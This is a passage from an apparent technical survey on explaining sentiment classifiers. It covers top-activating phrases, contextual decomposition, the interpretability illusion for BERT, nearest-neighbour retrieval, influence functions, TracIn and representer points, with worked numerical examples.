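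Reading the training sentences can explain why an unexpected phrase activates a filter. One three-word filter in the Yelp network supports the positive class. Jacovi and colleagues grouped the phrases that activate it by their slot scores and found two families. The first contains 83% of the phrases and consists mainly of praise, such as "was super intriguing". The second consists of phrases such as "go wrong when". "Go wrong" signals a positive review because Yelp reviewers nearly always write "can't go wrong" or "won't go wrong". The negation falls outside the filter's three words, so it is visible only in the full sentence.

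The same experiments give a reason to prefer real text to artificial text. One filter in the electronics network scores 9.0 on "saves delight invaluable", a phrase made by picking the best word for each slot separately. Its best phrase from actual reviews, "still working perfect", scores 6.42. Averaged over all filters, the best real phrase scores about 30% below the theoretical maximum. Jacovi and colleagues explain that a word can get a high slot score by accident, and that training won't correct the score if the word never occurs next to other high-scoring words. An artificial phrase can therefore activate a filter strongly without showing how the filter behaves on reviews.

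### Contextual decomposition

Many classifiers have no filters of fixed width. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network that updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each word. By the end of the sentence, the effects of all the words are mixed together. Contextual decomposition, introduced by Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, splits the final hidden state h_T into two parts:

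h_T = β_T + γ_T.

The first part of the hidden state, β_T, comes from a chosen phrase alone. The second, γ_T, contains everything that involves other words, including their interactions with the phrase. The classifier's last layer multiplies the hidden state by weights W, so the phrase's score is Wβ_T. Readers can interpret this score like a coefficient in logistic regression.

The difficulty is that an LSTM passes sums through curved functions and then multiplies the results. Contextual decomposition first replaces the curved function of a sum with a sum of separate contributions. For two terms y₁ and y₂ inside the function tanh, the contribution of y₁ is

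L(y₁) = ½ [tanh(y₁) + tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)].

This is the average effect of adding y₁ first and adding it second, as with Shapley values. The method then expands the products, adding terms with two contributions from the phrase to β_T and terms with one from the phrase and one from elsewhere to γ_T. It repeats this at every word.

Murdoch and colleagues tested the scores on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has labels for phrases as well as whole sentences, and on Yelp reviews. In the Yelp phrase "used to be my favorite", other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative because the phrase as a whole is negative. Contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one.

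For negation, they subtracted the scores of the parts from the score of the whole phrase. For "not bad" in the invented classifier, this difference is the bigram's coefficient, 2.9. In the trained LSTM, the difference clearly separated positive negations such as "isn't a bad film" from negative ones such as "isn't very interesting", while the corresponding deletion scores overlapped around zero.

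Since β_T is a list of numbers, it can also be used to find similar phrases. Murdoch and colleagues computed it for every word and every two-part combination, averaged it over all occurrences in the training and validation sets, and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" were "never dull", "n't drag", "never fails", "without sham" and "without missing". Those of "not entertaining" included "not funny" and "not engaging".

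These neighbours are sensible, and the first two for "not bad" share no words with it. The evidence consists of five such lists, and Murdoch and colleagues call it anecdotal. The method also returns phrases without the sentences that contain them. To get a training-example explanation, one would have to search the training set for "never dull" afterwards, or skip the averaging and rank individual sentences by the β_T of the phrase they contain. Another drawback of averaging is that it merges sincere uses of "not bad" with grudging ones.

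### Activation and effect on the prediction

A unit can be highly active on a review and still have almost no effect on the prediction. If a unit feeds directly into the last layer, its contribution to the logit is its activation multiplied by its output weight. For example, a unit with an activation of 5.0 and an output weight of 0.02 adds 0.1, while a unit with an activation of 1.2 and a weight of 1.5 adds 1.8. In this case, the top-activating sentences of the more active unit would be the wrong ones for explaining the prediction.

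The contribution can also mislead if the unit is active on nearly every review. If the second unit's activation averages 1.1 over all reviews, the unit raises the logit by only 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 more on this review than on a typical one. A display that chooses units by how far their contribution departs from its average would avoid this.

Jacovi and colleagues use the output weights to assign each filter to the class it supports, and then ask which activations are high enough to matter. The network keeps one value from every filter, even when nothing in the review matches. For example, in a positive review of an electronic product, "good protection" was the highest-scoring phrase for a filter assigned to the negative class. Listing this phrase among the reasons for the prediction would confuse the reader.

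They therefore set a threshold for each filter, choosing the lowest value at which the classifier's prediction matched the filter's class on 75% of the texts that exceeded it. Replacing every value below its filter's threshold with 0 removed about 44% of the values and slightly raised accuracy on film reviews. One filter lost 99.99% of its activations without harming the classifier, even though anyone could have listed its top sentences and given it a name.

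The experiment shows that low values are dispensable on average, but not that each one is irrelevant in each review, because the threshold is based on a correlation with the prediction. Output weights also don't help with units in earlier layers, such as most of those that Na and colleagues describe, because several further calculations lie between those units and the logit. The direct test for such units is ablation, which means setting the unit's activation to zero or to its average, running the rest of the network, and measuring how far the logit moves. Some researchers have shown users a unit's phrases and let them switch the unit off.

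### The interpretability illusion

The top sentences can mislead even as a description of what activates a unit. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer produces at the marker that opens every input. They treated each number as a neuron and used pre-trained BERT without fine-tuning. Their 624,712 sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

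Neuron 221 seemed easy to interpret from any one dataset, but the sentences that activated it most suggested a different concept in each. In the Quora data, they were questions about the meaning of particular songs. In the question-answering passages, they were statements that began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, they described characters taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

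To find out how common this is, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. Each set was either the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a random weighted mixture of all 768 neurons), or ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether the set was random. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons, 82% of the 33 random directions and 14% of the 29 random sets. Across the four collections, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

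The figure for random directions matters most to anyone who names units, because the top sentences for an arbitrary mixture of neurons looked as meaningful as those for a single neuron. Such a mixture is not expected to represent a concept, so a clear pattern in a unit's top ten sentences is poor evidence that the unit is dedicated to that pattern.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each collection covers a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from using BERT's representations, so the most extreme sentences in any direction come from different regions in each collection.

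The second cause is local similarity. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top ten for any direction may just be neighbours that share a topic. To test this, the researchers compared the distances between top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The overlap was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. They conclude that the patterns come mainly from local similarity. But both numbers are low on a scale from 0 to 1, so the test supports this cause but doesn't show how much of the effect it explains.

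The third cause is the annotators, who differed widely in how readily they saw patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 in 25 sets. Unusual sentences also contribute. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48% of the top places, although the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them.

The recommended remedy is to test an interpretation on several datasets, and some interpretations do hold across them. The researchers sorted each dataset's sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and counted how often a given word occurred in each group. Within a single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily across all five groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four datasets, but chance would produce almost none. So BERT has some directions that are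 consistently related to particular words, but the top ten sentences are a poor way to find them.

None of this evidence comes from reviews or a sentiment classifier, and a network trained to separate two classes may have more consistent units. How much the problem matters also depends on what is claimed about a unit. Suppose a unit's top sentences are complaints about dull plots in film reviews and about dead batteries in electronics reviews. Someone explaining a prediction about a film review can fairly use the film sentences, but shouldn't conclude that the unit detects dull plots wherever the classifier is used. Na and colleagues drew their aligned concepts from the training set alone, so their descriptions of units are limited in the same way.

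### Testing a description of a unit

The ten training sentences that activate a unit most strongly show only a tiny part of what it does. If a unit is active on 8,000 of 100,000 training sentences, the top ten are about 0.1% of those 8,000. The other 7,990 may contain different phrases, and if the unit has a large output weight, its moderate activations on them can decide many predictions. The simplest way to see these sentences is to sample from the whole range of activations, including zero.

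Low-scoring phrases can be as informative as high-scoring ones. A positive filter in the electronics network scores 9.42 on "is surprisingly good" but 1.7 on "is not good", because "not" in the second slot contributes −3.4. Jacovi and colleagues found such cases by searching for low-scoring phrases that differ by one word from a high-scoring one. These cases show that the filter has learned to give negated praise a low score, which a list of its top phrases could not reveal.

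New sentences test whether a description predicts activations. They can come from another collection or be written to distinguish between two explanations that fit the same list. Such tests matter more now that language models write many of the descriptions. These often describe features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature represents one concept, even where single neurons respond to several.

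Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features, shows two machine-written descriptions of one feature of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as superlatives of extreme negativity such as "worst", and GPT-4o mini described it as references to the term "worst", particularly in negative contexts. Both would fit a list of texts full of the word "worst", but only the first suggests that the feature would activate on "the ugliest film of the year". Running that phrase through the model would help to decide between them.

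In a fuller test, a person or another model predicts the activations from the description without seeing them. If a description picks out all 10 texts that activate a feature strongly but only 4 of the 10 that activate it moderately, its success rate is 100% on the top texts and 70% on the whole set. A published score therefore means little unless the researchers report how they chose the test texts.

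A description that predicts when a feature activates still doesn't establish what the feature does to the output. Neuronpedia also lists the word fragments whose scores the feature lowers most, and for the "worst" feature they include "arij", "alde" and "ulton", which have no obvious connection with negativity. This is consistent with the texts that activate the feature, because it belongs to an early layer and later layers can use it in ways that such a list doesn't capture. Here too, finding the feature's effect requires removing it and rerunning the model.

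The usual quality measures for sparse autoencoders are useful but don't establish what a network computes. To help interpret them, researchers can train the same autoencoder on a baseline network with random weights and have the same model describe its features. If those descriptions predict activations as well as the trained network's do, a good score can't show that the trained network has learned the concepts in question. The score may instead reflect regularities in the text. For example, a feature that responds to one common word is easy to describe even in a network that can't tell a good review from a bad one.

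## Finding the nearest and the most influential training sentences

The nearest and the most influential training sentences depend on the review being explained, unlike a unit's top-activating sentences. Finding the nearest ones takes only a search, but finding the most influential ones requires estimating each training sentence's effect on the prediction.

### Retrieving the nearest sentences

Retrieval works as follows:

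1. Choose a hidden layer of the trained classifier.
2. Run the input through the classifier and record that layer's activations as a list of numbers.
3. Do the same for every training sentence and store the lists, so that later searches can reuse them.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the input's list and each stored list.
5. Show the training sentences with the highest values, along with their labels.

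ExMatchina, an open-source tool by Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, uses the activations after the last convolutional layer. For an input x and a training sentence t, it calculates

cos(A(x), A(t)) = Σᵢ Aᵢ(x) Aᵢ(t) / [ √(Σᵢ Aᵢ(x)²) × √(Σᵢ Aᵢ(t)²) ],

where Aᵢ(x) is the i-th activation in that layer. Dividing by the two square roots removes the effect of overall size, so a sentence that activates the same units twice as strongly still has a cosine of 1.

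Jeyakumar and colleagues applied ExMatchina to a network that classifies tweets. For "Cooking with my stepfather", which the network labelled positive, it returned "joggin'… with my mom!", "shopping with my bestst!" and "glee club party." The third tweet shares no words with the input. These examples suggest that the network has learned to treat time spent with other people as positive, but they aren't conclusive. The cosine counts every activation equally, so two tweets can be close because of units that have almost no effect on the logit.

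### Choosing a layer and a measure

The choice of measure can change which training sentence ranks first. Suppose a layer has two units, and their activations on the input are (2, 1).

| Training sentence | Activations | Cosine | Distance | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | 1.00 | 2.24 | 10 |
| B | (2, 0) | 0.89 | 1.00 | 4 |
| C | (5, 1) | 0.96 | 3.00 | 11 |

Cosine similarity ranks A first, straight-line distance ranks B first, and the dot product (the numerator of the cosine formula) ranks C first. The dot product favours sentences with large activations, so a few such sentences can rank first for many different inputs.

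The nearest training sentences also depend on which layer the software uses for the comparison. In a convolutional network, each filter produces one number per position, and the network then keeps the largest. If the software compares these numbers position by position, "not bad" at the start of one review and at the end of another will activate different entries, and the filter will add nothing to the reviews' similarity. Comparing only the largest values avoids this. Jeyakumar and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer partly because, in their experience, it generally gave the best explanations.

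Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, tested 14 measures more systematically. They used two image datasets, two text datasets and two datasets of tables, with logistic regression and neural networks as classifiers. The texts were questions and news articles, not reviews. They repeated each test ten times, with 500 test inputs each time, and set three minimum requirements:

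- A measure should rank the training examples differently for a trained network and for one with random weights. Otherwise, the ranking doesn't depend on what the network learned.
- The top example should have the same label as the model's prediction.
- The top example should belong to the same subclass as the input. To test this, Hanawa and colleagues merged the original classes at random into two new ones, trained a classifier on those, and checked whether the top example came from the input's original class.

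For a sentiment classifier, the subclass requirement would mean explaining a complaint about a dead battery with another complaint about a battery, not one about late delivery. The results for cosine similarity were:

| What the cosine compares | Depends on training | Same label | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | No | 67% | 62% |
| Last hidden layer | Yes | 89% | 64% |
| All hidden layers together | Not reliably | 87% | 74% |

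The last hidden layer is the only one of these options that passed the randomisation test, but it found the right subclass less often than all the layers together. This is probably because the last layer mostly keeps information that separates the labels and loses some of the detail that makes two complaints similar. Results varied a lot between datasets and models, so the gap between the averages of 89% and 87% means little. Replacing the cosine with the dot product lowered the last hidden layer's same-label rate to 58%.

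The network that supplies the representations must also have learned the task. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested this outside sentiment, on sentence pairs where a model wrongly judged that one sentence followed from the other because they shared many words. The nearest training examples should also have high word overlap. The average overlap was 0.56 when the nearest examples were found using the trained model's own representations and cosine similarity. It was 0.38 with a general-purpose sentence encoder that had not learned the task, slightly below the 0.40 for random examples.

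### Classifiers that use examples in their calculation

An ordinary classifier doesn't use its training sentences after training, so deleting them all wouldn't change any of its predictions. A list of nearest sentences therefore comes from a separate comparison made after the prediction.

A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training sentences closest to the input and outputs their most common label. Suppose k is 3 and the closest sentences to "not bad at all" are "not bad for a sequel" (positive), "the soup was not bad at all" (positive) and "bad from start to finish" (negative). The prediction is positive by two votes to one. If the fourth-closest sentence is negative, deleting either positive sentence reverses the prediction. The list of neighbours fully accounts for the vote, but it doesn't explain why those sentences were the closest.

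Prototype models compare the input with a small set of learned examples instead of the whole training set. In the version by Hase and Bansal, a neural network g turns the input into a list of numbers, and the score of class c is

f(x)_c = max over p in P_c of exp(−‖g(x) − p‖²),

where P_c is the set of prototypes for that class and ‖g(x) − p‖² is the squared distance from the input to a prototype. If the closest positive prototype is at a squared distance of 0.5 and the closest negative one is at 1.6, the scores are 0.61 and 0.20, and the model predicts positive. For film reviews, Hase and Bansal gave each class 40 prototypes. The maximum keeps the explanation short, because only one prototype determines each class's score and moving any of the others slightly would change nothing.

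Their display also scores each input word by setting its embedding to zero and measuring the change in the model's output. It shows at most six words and leaves out those with scores below a small threshold. In their example film review, no word passes the threshold, so the display shows the prototype but not which words made the input similar to it.

A prototype model is a separate classifier, so it can't directly explain one that a company already uses. In one condition, Hase and Bansal reduced this problem by copying the existing classifier's feature layers into the prototype model and keeping them fixed during training. The two models then represent sentences the same way, but they calculate the final score differently and can disagree about a review.

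### Leave-one-out retraining

The most direct way to measure a training sentence's influence is to remove the sentence, retrain the classifier, and compare the two classifiers' outputs. Researchers usually compare the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to a label. A higher probability means a lower loss. For example, if the probability of "positive" is 0.65, the loss for that label is 0.43.

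Leave-one-out retraining is too slow to do for every sentence, so it serves mainly as a target for faster methods to estimate. Even when it is feasible, it has two weaknesses as a target.

One weakness of the leave-one-out effect is that training is partly random, for example in the order of the sentences. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the effect is highly sensitive to this randomness. If retraining on the same data can move a probability by 0.02, a difference of 0.001 after removing a sentence is hard to interpret.

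The other weakness is that when a sentence has copies in the training set, each copy's measured influence can be small even if their combined influence is large. Suppose a classifier has a single weight w and is trained on 100 copies of one positive sentence. Training minimises the total loss plus a penalty of w²/2, which discourages large weights. This classifier gives the sentence a logit of 3.36. Removing one copy lowers the logit by only 0.008, although removing all 100 would lower it to 0. Near copies have a similar effect, and they are common in reviews, where thousands of people write "great product, works perfectly".

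### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Removing a sentence from a training set of n sentences means reducing its weight in the average loss from 1/n to 0. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, calculate how fast the loss on the input would start to change as the weight changes, then assume that it continues to change at the same rate. The estimated increase in loss on input x after removing sentence z is

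(1/n) × ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z changes with each of the model's learned numbers, or parameters. ∇L(x) is the same list for the input x. The Hessian, H, describes how the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. Multiplying by its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the training set constrains the parameters. If only one review contains the word "soporific", no other sentence directly constrains that word's weight, so removing the review can change the weight a lot.

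Koh and Liang show that, for logistic regression, the estimate differs from similarity. It includes the similarity of the two texts, adjusted by H⁻¹, but multiplies this by one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the training sentence's own label. That factor is 0.02 for a sentence whose label has a probability of 0.98, and 0.60 for one whose label has a probability of 0.40. Surprising sentences therefore have more influence than typical ones. An influential example can also have a different label from the predicted one. In an image experiment, some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish were pictures of dogs.

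The derivation assumes that training has found the exact minimum of the loss and that the loss is strictly convex, so it has a single lowest point. Neural networks usually violate both conditions. Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a small network for recognising handwritten digits, whose training had not fully converged. For the 100 most influential training images, the estimated and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. This is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters and used 10% of the dataset. They checked each image by removing it and continuing training from the existing parameters, so the test left out most of the randomness of a full retraining.

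For larger models, the Hessian is the main difficulty. Pezeshkpour and colleagues estimate that storing it for BERT would take about 12 petabytes (12 million gigabytes). Software avoids storing it by approximating the product H⁻¹∇L(x), or by calculating influence only for the last layer or last few layers.

Displays also differ in what a positive score means. Koh and Liang's basic score measures how the loss changes when a training sentence is given more weight, so a helpful sentence has a negative score. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the method to text classifiers, and there a positive score means that removing the sentence should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. The paper also standardises scores across the training set, so zero represents the average effect, and a sentence with a small positive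 effect gets a negative score if the average is larger.

### Tracing the loss during training

TracIn measures a sentence's influence during the original training run. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from an ideal version for a classifier that trains on one sentence at a time. In this version, the influence of sentence z on input x is the net fall in the loss on x over all the training steps that use z. Added over all training sentences, these scores equal the fall in the loss on x between the start and end of training.

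This would mean measuring the loss on x at every training step, before anyone knows which reviews will need an explanation. The practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training:

TracInCP(z, x) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z; θᵢ) · ∇L(x; θᵢ).

Here θᵢ is the i-th checkpoint and ηᵢ is the step size, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The dot product is positive when a step that lowers the loss on z also lowers the loss on x. For example, if the dot products at three checkpoints are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 and the step size is 0.1, the score is 0.26. Using only the last checkpoint would give 0.01, since the dot products tend to get smaller as the classifier improves and its gradients shrink.

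The formula treats the loss as changing linearly during each training step, and it uses parameters saved at checkpoints in place of those the model had when it trained on z. On handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the linear estimate and the actual change in loss at a step. The second approximation is more of a concern. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate, and Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the fuller calculation better than the final checkpoint did.

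*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows the parameters over time, while the other methods the paper covers define influence through changes to the training set. If the training set contains several copies of "great product, works perfectly", TracIn credits each copy for the training steps that used it, even if removing that copy would change nothing. A large TracIn score is therefore evidence of how the classifier reached its current state, but not of how a classifier trained without the sentence would behave.

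The checkpoint formula can also score a sentence that was never in the training set, by estimating the effect it would have had at each checkpoint. A high score for such a sentence can't explain the prediction, so the software should search only sentences used in training.

### Representer points

Representer points divide the logit among the training sentences. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, prove that under two conditions a network's logit for an input x is exactly

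logit(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ (fᵢ · f_x), with αᵢ = (yᵢ − pᵢ) / (2λn).

The second formula is the two-label version. The lists fᵢ and f_x contain the last hidden layer's activations for training sentence i and for the input, and their dot product measures similarity. The label yᵢ is 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and pᵢ is the classifier's probability that sentence i is positive. The difference yᵢ − pᵢ is the residual, the part of the label that the classifier hasn't fitted. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights in the last layer.

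The theorem requires that the classifier be trained with this penalty until the gradient for the last layer is zero. Most existing classifiers don't meet these conditions exactly, so Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer with the penalty while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. The decomposition then describes the refitted layer and approximates the original classifier.

To see how similarity and contribution can differ, suppose that 2λn is 1 and that every list of activations has a length of 1, so the dot product is the cosine. Two invented training sentences contribute to the logit for "not bad at all":

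| Training sentence | Label | Probability of positive | Residual | Similarity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the soup was not bad at all" | Positive | 0.98 | +0.02 | 0.95 | +0.019 |
| "not bad to look at, but it broke in a week" | Negative | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.40 | −0.24 |

The nearer sentence adds 0.019 to the logit, while the farther one subtracts 0.24, more than twelve times as much. A display of nearest sentences would show the soup review and might leave out the one about the broken product. The soup review contributes little because the classifier already fits it almost perfectly, whereas it still misclassifies the review of the broken product.

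The contribution of −0.24 differs from the effect of removing the sentence and retraining, because retraining would also change the other sentences' residuals and, in a neural network, the activations. The two differ even in the single-weight classifier. If it trains on two copies of a positive sentence, its logit for that sentence is about 0.675, and each copy contributes half of this, or 0.337. Removing one copy and retraining lowers the logit by only 0.274, because the remaining copy's residual rises from 0.337 to 0.401. An influence function applied to the logit would estimate a fall of 0.233. The three numbers differ because they measure different quantities.

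Yeh and colleagues give one sentiment example, from a recurrent network trained on IMDb film reviews. The network labelled an angry review of a horror sequel as negative. The training review that contributed most to this prediction was scathing about a television series. The one that contributed most against it also used negative language but had a positive label. According to Yeh and colleagues, the negativity came from a character in the film rather than the reviewer. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and one example isn't enough to tell how often such pairs make sense.

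Working with the logit also avoids a problem with loss-based influence estimates, which can shrink to zero when a classifier is very confident because its loss is then almost flat. In an experiment with 1,000 test images, every training image had an influence of exactly zero on over 300 of them, while the representer values remained usable. However, Madsen and colleagues point out that representer points depend only on the final layer's representation, whereas influence functions can account for the whole model.

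### Why large gradients distort the ranking

Hanawa and colleagues also ran their three tests on five gradient-based measures. All five passed the randomisation test, but the top-ranked training example had the predicted label in only 37% of cases for influence functions and 70% for the plain dot product of gradients. The cosine of the gradients reached 99.6% and had the highest subclass score of any measure, at 75%.

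The failures happened for the same reason that sentence C ranks first in the dot-product column. A few training examples had very large gradients, so they ranked first for many unrelated inputs. Dividing by the length of each gradient, as the cosine does, removes this advantage. Pezeshkpour and colleagues saw a similar pattern in text, where the plain influence ranking tended to return the same high-loss training examples whatever the input.

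Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of the gradients for similarity-based explanations. For a sentiment classifier, however, its near-perfect score on the label test partly follows from its formula. They show that in logistic regression this measure equals the cosine of the two texts multiplied by the cosine of their residuals. With only two labels, the second factor is +1 when the labels match and −1 when they don't. If the features are word counts, which can't be negative, a training sentence with the opposite label can therefore never score above zero.

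The label and subclass tests measure whether an explanation will seem plausible to a reader, which is how Hanawa and colleagues present them. They are fair tests of a display meant to show similar cases. They are less suitable for measuring influence, since a sentence with the opposite label can affect a prediction, as in the broken product example.

### Removing sentences and retraining

A better test of influence is to remove the sentences that a method ranks highest and retrain. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did this for 50 test sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, using a BERT classifier with an accuracy of 90.6%. For each test sentence, they removed the top 50 or 500 training sentences and measured the fall in the probability of the label the classifier had originally predicted. The gradient-based methods used only the last layer.

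| Method | Fall after removing 50 | Fall after removing 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| Nearest, by distance | 0.028 | 0.540 |
| Nearest, by cosine | 0.072 | 0.430 |
| Influence functions | 0.054 | 0.526 |
| Representer points | 0.114 | 0.490 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.082 | 0.528 |

With 500 sentences removed, every method did much better than random choice, and plain distance had the largest effect in the table. With 50 removed, representer points did best and distance was no better than random choice. The random removals had a standard deviation of about 0.02, so most of the other differences in the first column are too small to rank the methods with confidence.

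In that column, removing 50 influential sentences lowers the probability by only 0.05 to 0.11. If a display shows three such sentences, removing any one of them would probably have an effect too small to distinguish from retraining noise. The ranking may still identify the right region of the training set, but a reader shouldn't assume that the top sentence caused the prediction.

The results for 500 sentences also don't confirm the individual scores, because the effect of removing a group can differ from the sum of the separate effects. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) explain that removing a large group can change the parameters too much for a straight-line estimate to be accurate. Adding a second-order term brought their estimates closer to the results of retraining in linear models.

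The simpler methods are much faster. On Pezeshkpour and colleagues' hardware, computing influence functions for BERT's top five layers took about five minutes per test sentence, or six days for the treebank's 1,821 test sentences. Using only the last layer took less than a hundredth of a second per sentence, and a similarity search took less than a ten-thousandth. The rankings from the top five layers and from the last layer were highly correlated, and leaving out the Hessian also changed the order little. For BERT on this dataset, the slower calculation seems to add little, although nobody compared its full ranking with leave-one-out retraining.

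### Fine-tuned language models

Many sentiment classifiers are now large language models fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled examples. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, which have about seven billion parameters each. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. One of their tasks used 1,000 sentences in five categories of emotion.

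The training sentence with the greatest estimated influence had the same emotion as the test sentence in 27% to 33% of cases for Llama 2 and 36% to 44% for Mistral, depending on which of the three influence methods was used. Guessing would match about 20% of the time if the five categories are equally common. Choosing the training sentence whose internal representation was most similar to the test sentence's gave a match in 88.5% of cases for Llama 2 and 92.2% for Mistral.

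Li and colleagues give three reasons for the poor results: the approximations to the Hessian calculation are inaccurate at this scale, fine-tuning may not have converged, and a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. The third is the most fundamental, because faster computers and longer training wouldn't remove it.

However, this task assumes that the most influential sentence should have the same emotion, and it doesn't check this by retraining. A representation that separates the five emotions will do well on it whether or not the sentences it retrieves affected the model. The experiment is strong evidence that similarity is better for finding sentences with the same label in these models, but weaker evidence that the influence estimates are wrong about the effect of removing a training sentence. Still, scores this close to chance give little reason to trust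 those estimates.

### What counts as a training sentence for a prompted model

A general-purpose language model can also classify a review as positive or negative without being fine-tuned on sentiment. A "training sentence" could then be a passage from pretraining, in which the model learned to predict text from a huge collection of documents that mostly have no sentiment labels, or an example from later training, in which the developer taught the model to follow instructions.

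Examples in the prompt differ from training examples because they affect the output without changing the model's parameters. If a prompt includes five labelled reviews, a user can score each one as they would a word, by deleting it and measuring how the output changes, without estimating influence. This is an attribution score for part of the input, even though the deleted text looks like a training example.

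Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence methods find the pretraining passages from which a model learned something. They trained versions of GPT-2 on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They then trained matching models without any sentences that had a chosen property, such as a particular fact or a grammatical construction. One construction was the use of words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation. If only the full model preferred the correct sentence to an incorrect one, it must have learned the difference from the removed sentences, and an influence method should rank them highly.

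Passages with high influence scores were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the property itself. How often they did, and how they were relevant otherwise, varied with the property, model size and influence method. For sentiment, this suggests that the most influential passages for "not bad at all" might be about films or share its grammar without expressing a mild compliment. The result may not carry over, because the study covers grammar and facts and its models are small by current standards.

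Sindlinger and colleagues also subtract a passage's influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one, which cancels much of what the two sentences have in common. A similar method could help with sentiment by measuring how much more a passage raised the likelihood of "positive" than of "negative". A passage that merely taught the model to answer with a single word would then score close to zero.

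Even with full access to the model and its training text, a complete search takes a lot of computation. For the grammatical constructions, Sindlinger and colleagues scored only a sample of five million sentences, so a more influential passage could lie outside it. People who use a commercial model through an online service usually can't run such a search, because influence methods require the model's gradients and both kinds of retrieval require the training text.

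## What each kind of explanation allows one to conclude

A positive score on "bad" in "not bad at all" does not establish that the classifier treats the word as praise, and a similar training sentence does not establish that the classifier learned from it. The table below shows whether each of seven claims follows from each of the four kinds of explanation. Where a cell names a condition, the explanation gives some reason to expect the claim to be true, but only a further test can establish it. "No" means that the explanation gives little or no reason to expect the claim to be true.

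| Claim | Attribution scores | Top-activating sentences | Nearest sentences | Influential sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This word raised the score here | Follows, relative to the method's reference input | No | No | No |
| Changing it would change the label | Only if a rerun on the edited text changes the label | No | No | No |
| The word acts this way in other sentences | Only if its scores in many new sentences agree | No | No | No |
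| The unit detects this pattern | No | Only if the pattern predicts activations on new sentences | No | No |
| The model learned this from these sentences | No | Only if the behaviour disappears after retraining without them | Same test | Same test |
| Removing them would change the prediction | No | No | Only if retraining without them changes it | Same test |
| The prediction is correct | No | No | No | No |

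### Scores for the words of one review

Even the first claim depends on the reference input. For example, in the invented classifier, "bad" has a positive deletion score in "not bad at all" but a slightly negative Shapley value.

The second claim is about cause and effect. Sarpong and Commey distinguish an attribution score from a causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if someone altered the feature from outside. Most methods compute associations relative to a reference. These are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers rarely state those assumptions. Anyone who can run a text classifier can alter the feature and see the result, but they have to specify the alteration. Deleting "bad" makes the prediction negative, but replacing it with "awful" might not, because the result depends on the weights for "awful" and "not awful", which don't affect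 any score for the original sentence.

An attribution score measures how much a word contributes to a prediction, but not why the model learned to use that word. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives the example of an attribution map that highlights a zebra's stripes without showing whether the network learned about stripes from zebras or from unrelated patterns in its training set. Similarly, "8" might have a high score in a film review that ends with "8/10". The score could be the same whether the classifier learned to use "8" from reviewers' ratings or from praise for the eighth film in a popular series.

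### From one review to the whole model

The third claim extends a score to sentences that nobody has scored. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, propose a way to check such extensions. They write each one as a rule with two parts, a condition that selects words and a range in which the scores of those words should fall. Three measures describe how good the rule is:

- Coverage is the share of all words that meet the condition.
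- Validity is the share of covered words whose scores fall in the range.
- Sharpness is 1 minus the probability that the score of a randomly chosen word falls in the range.

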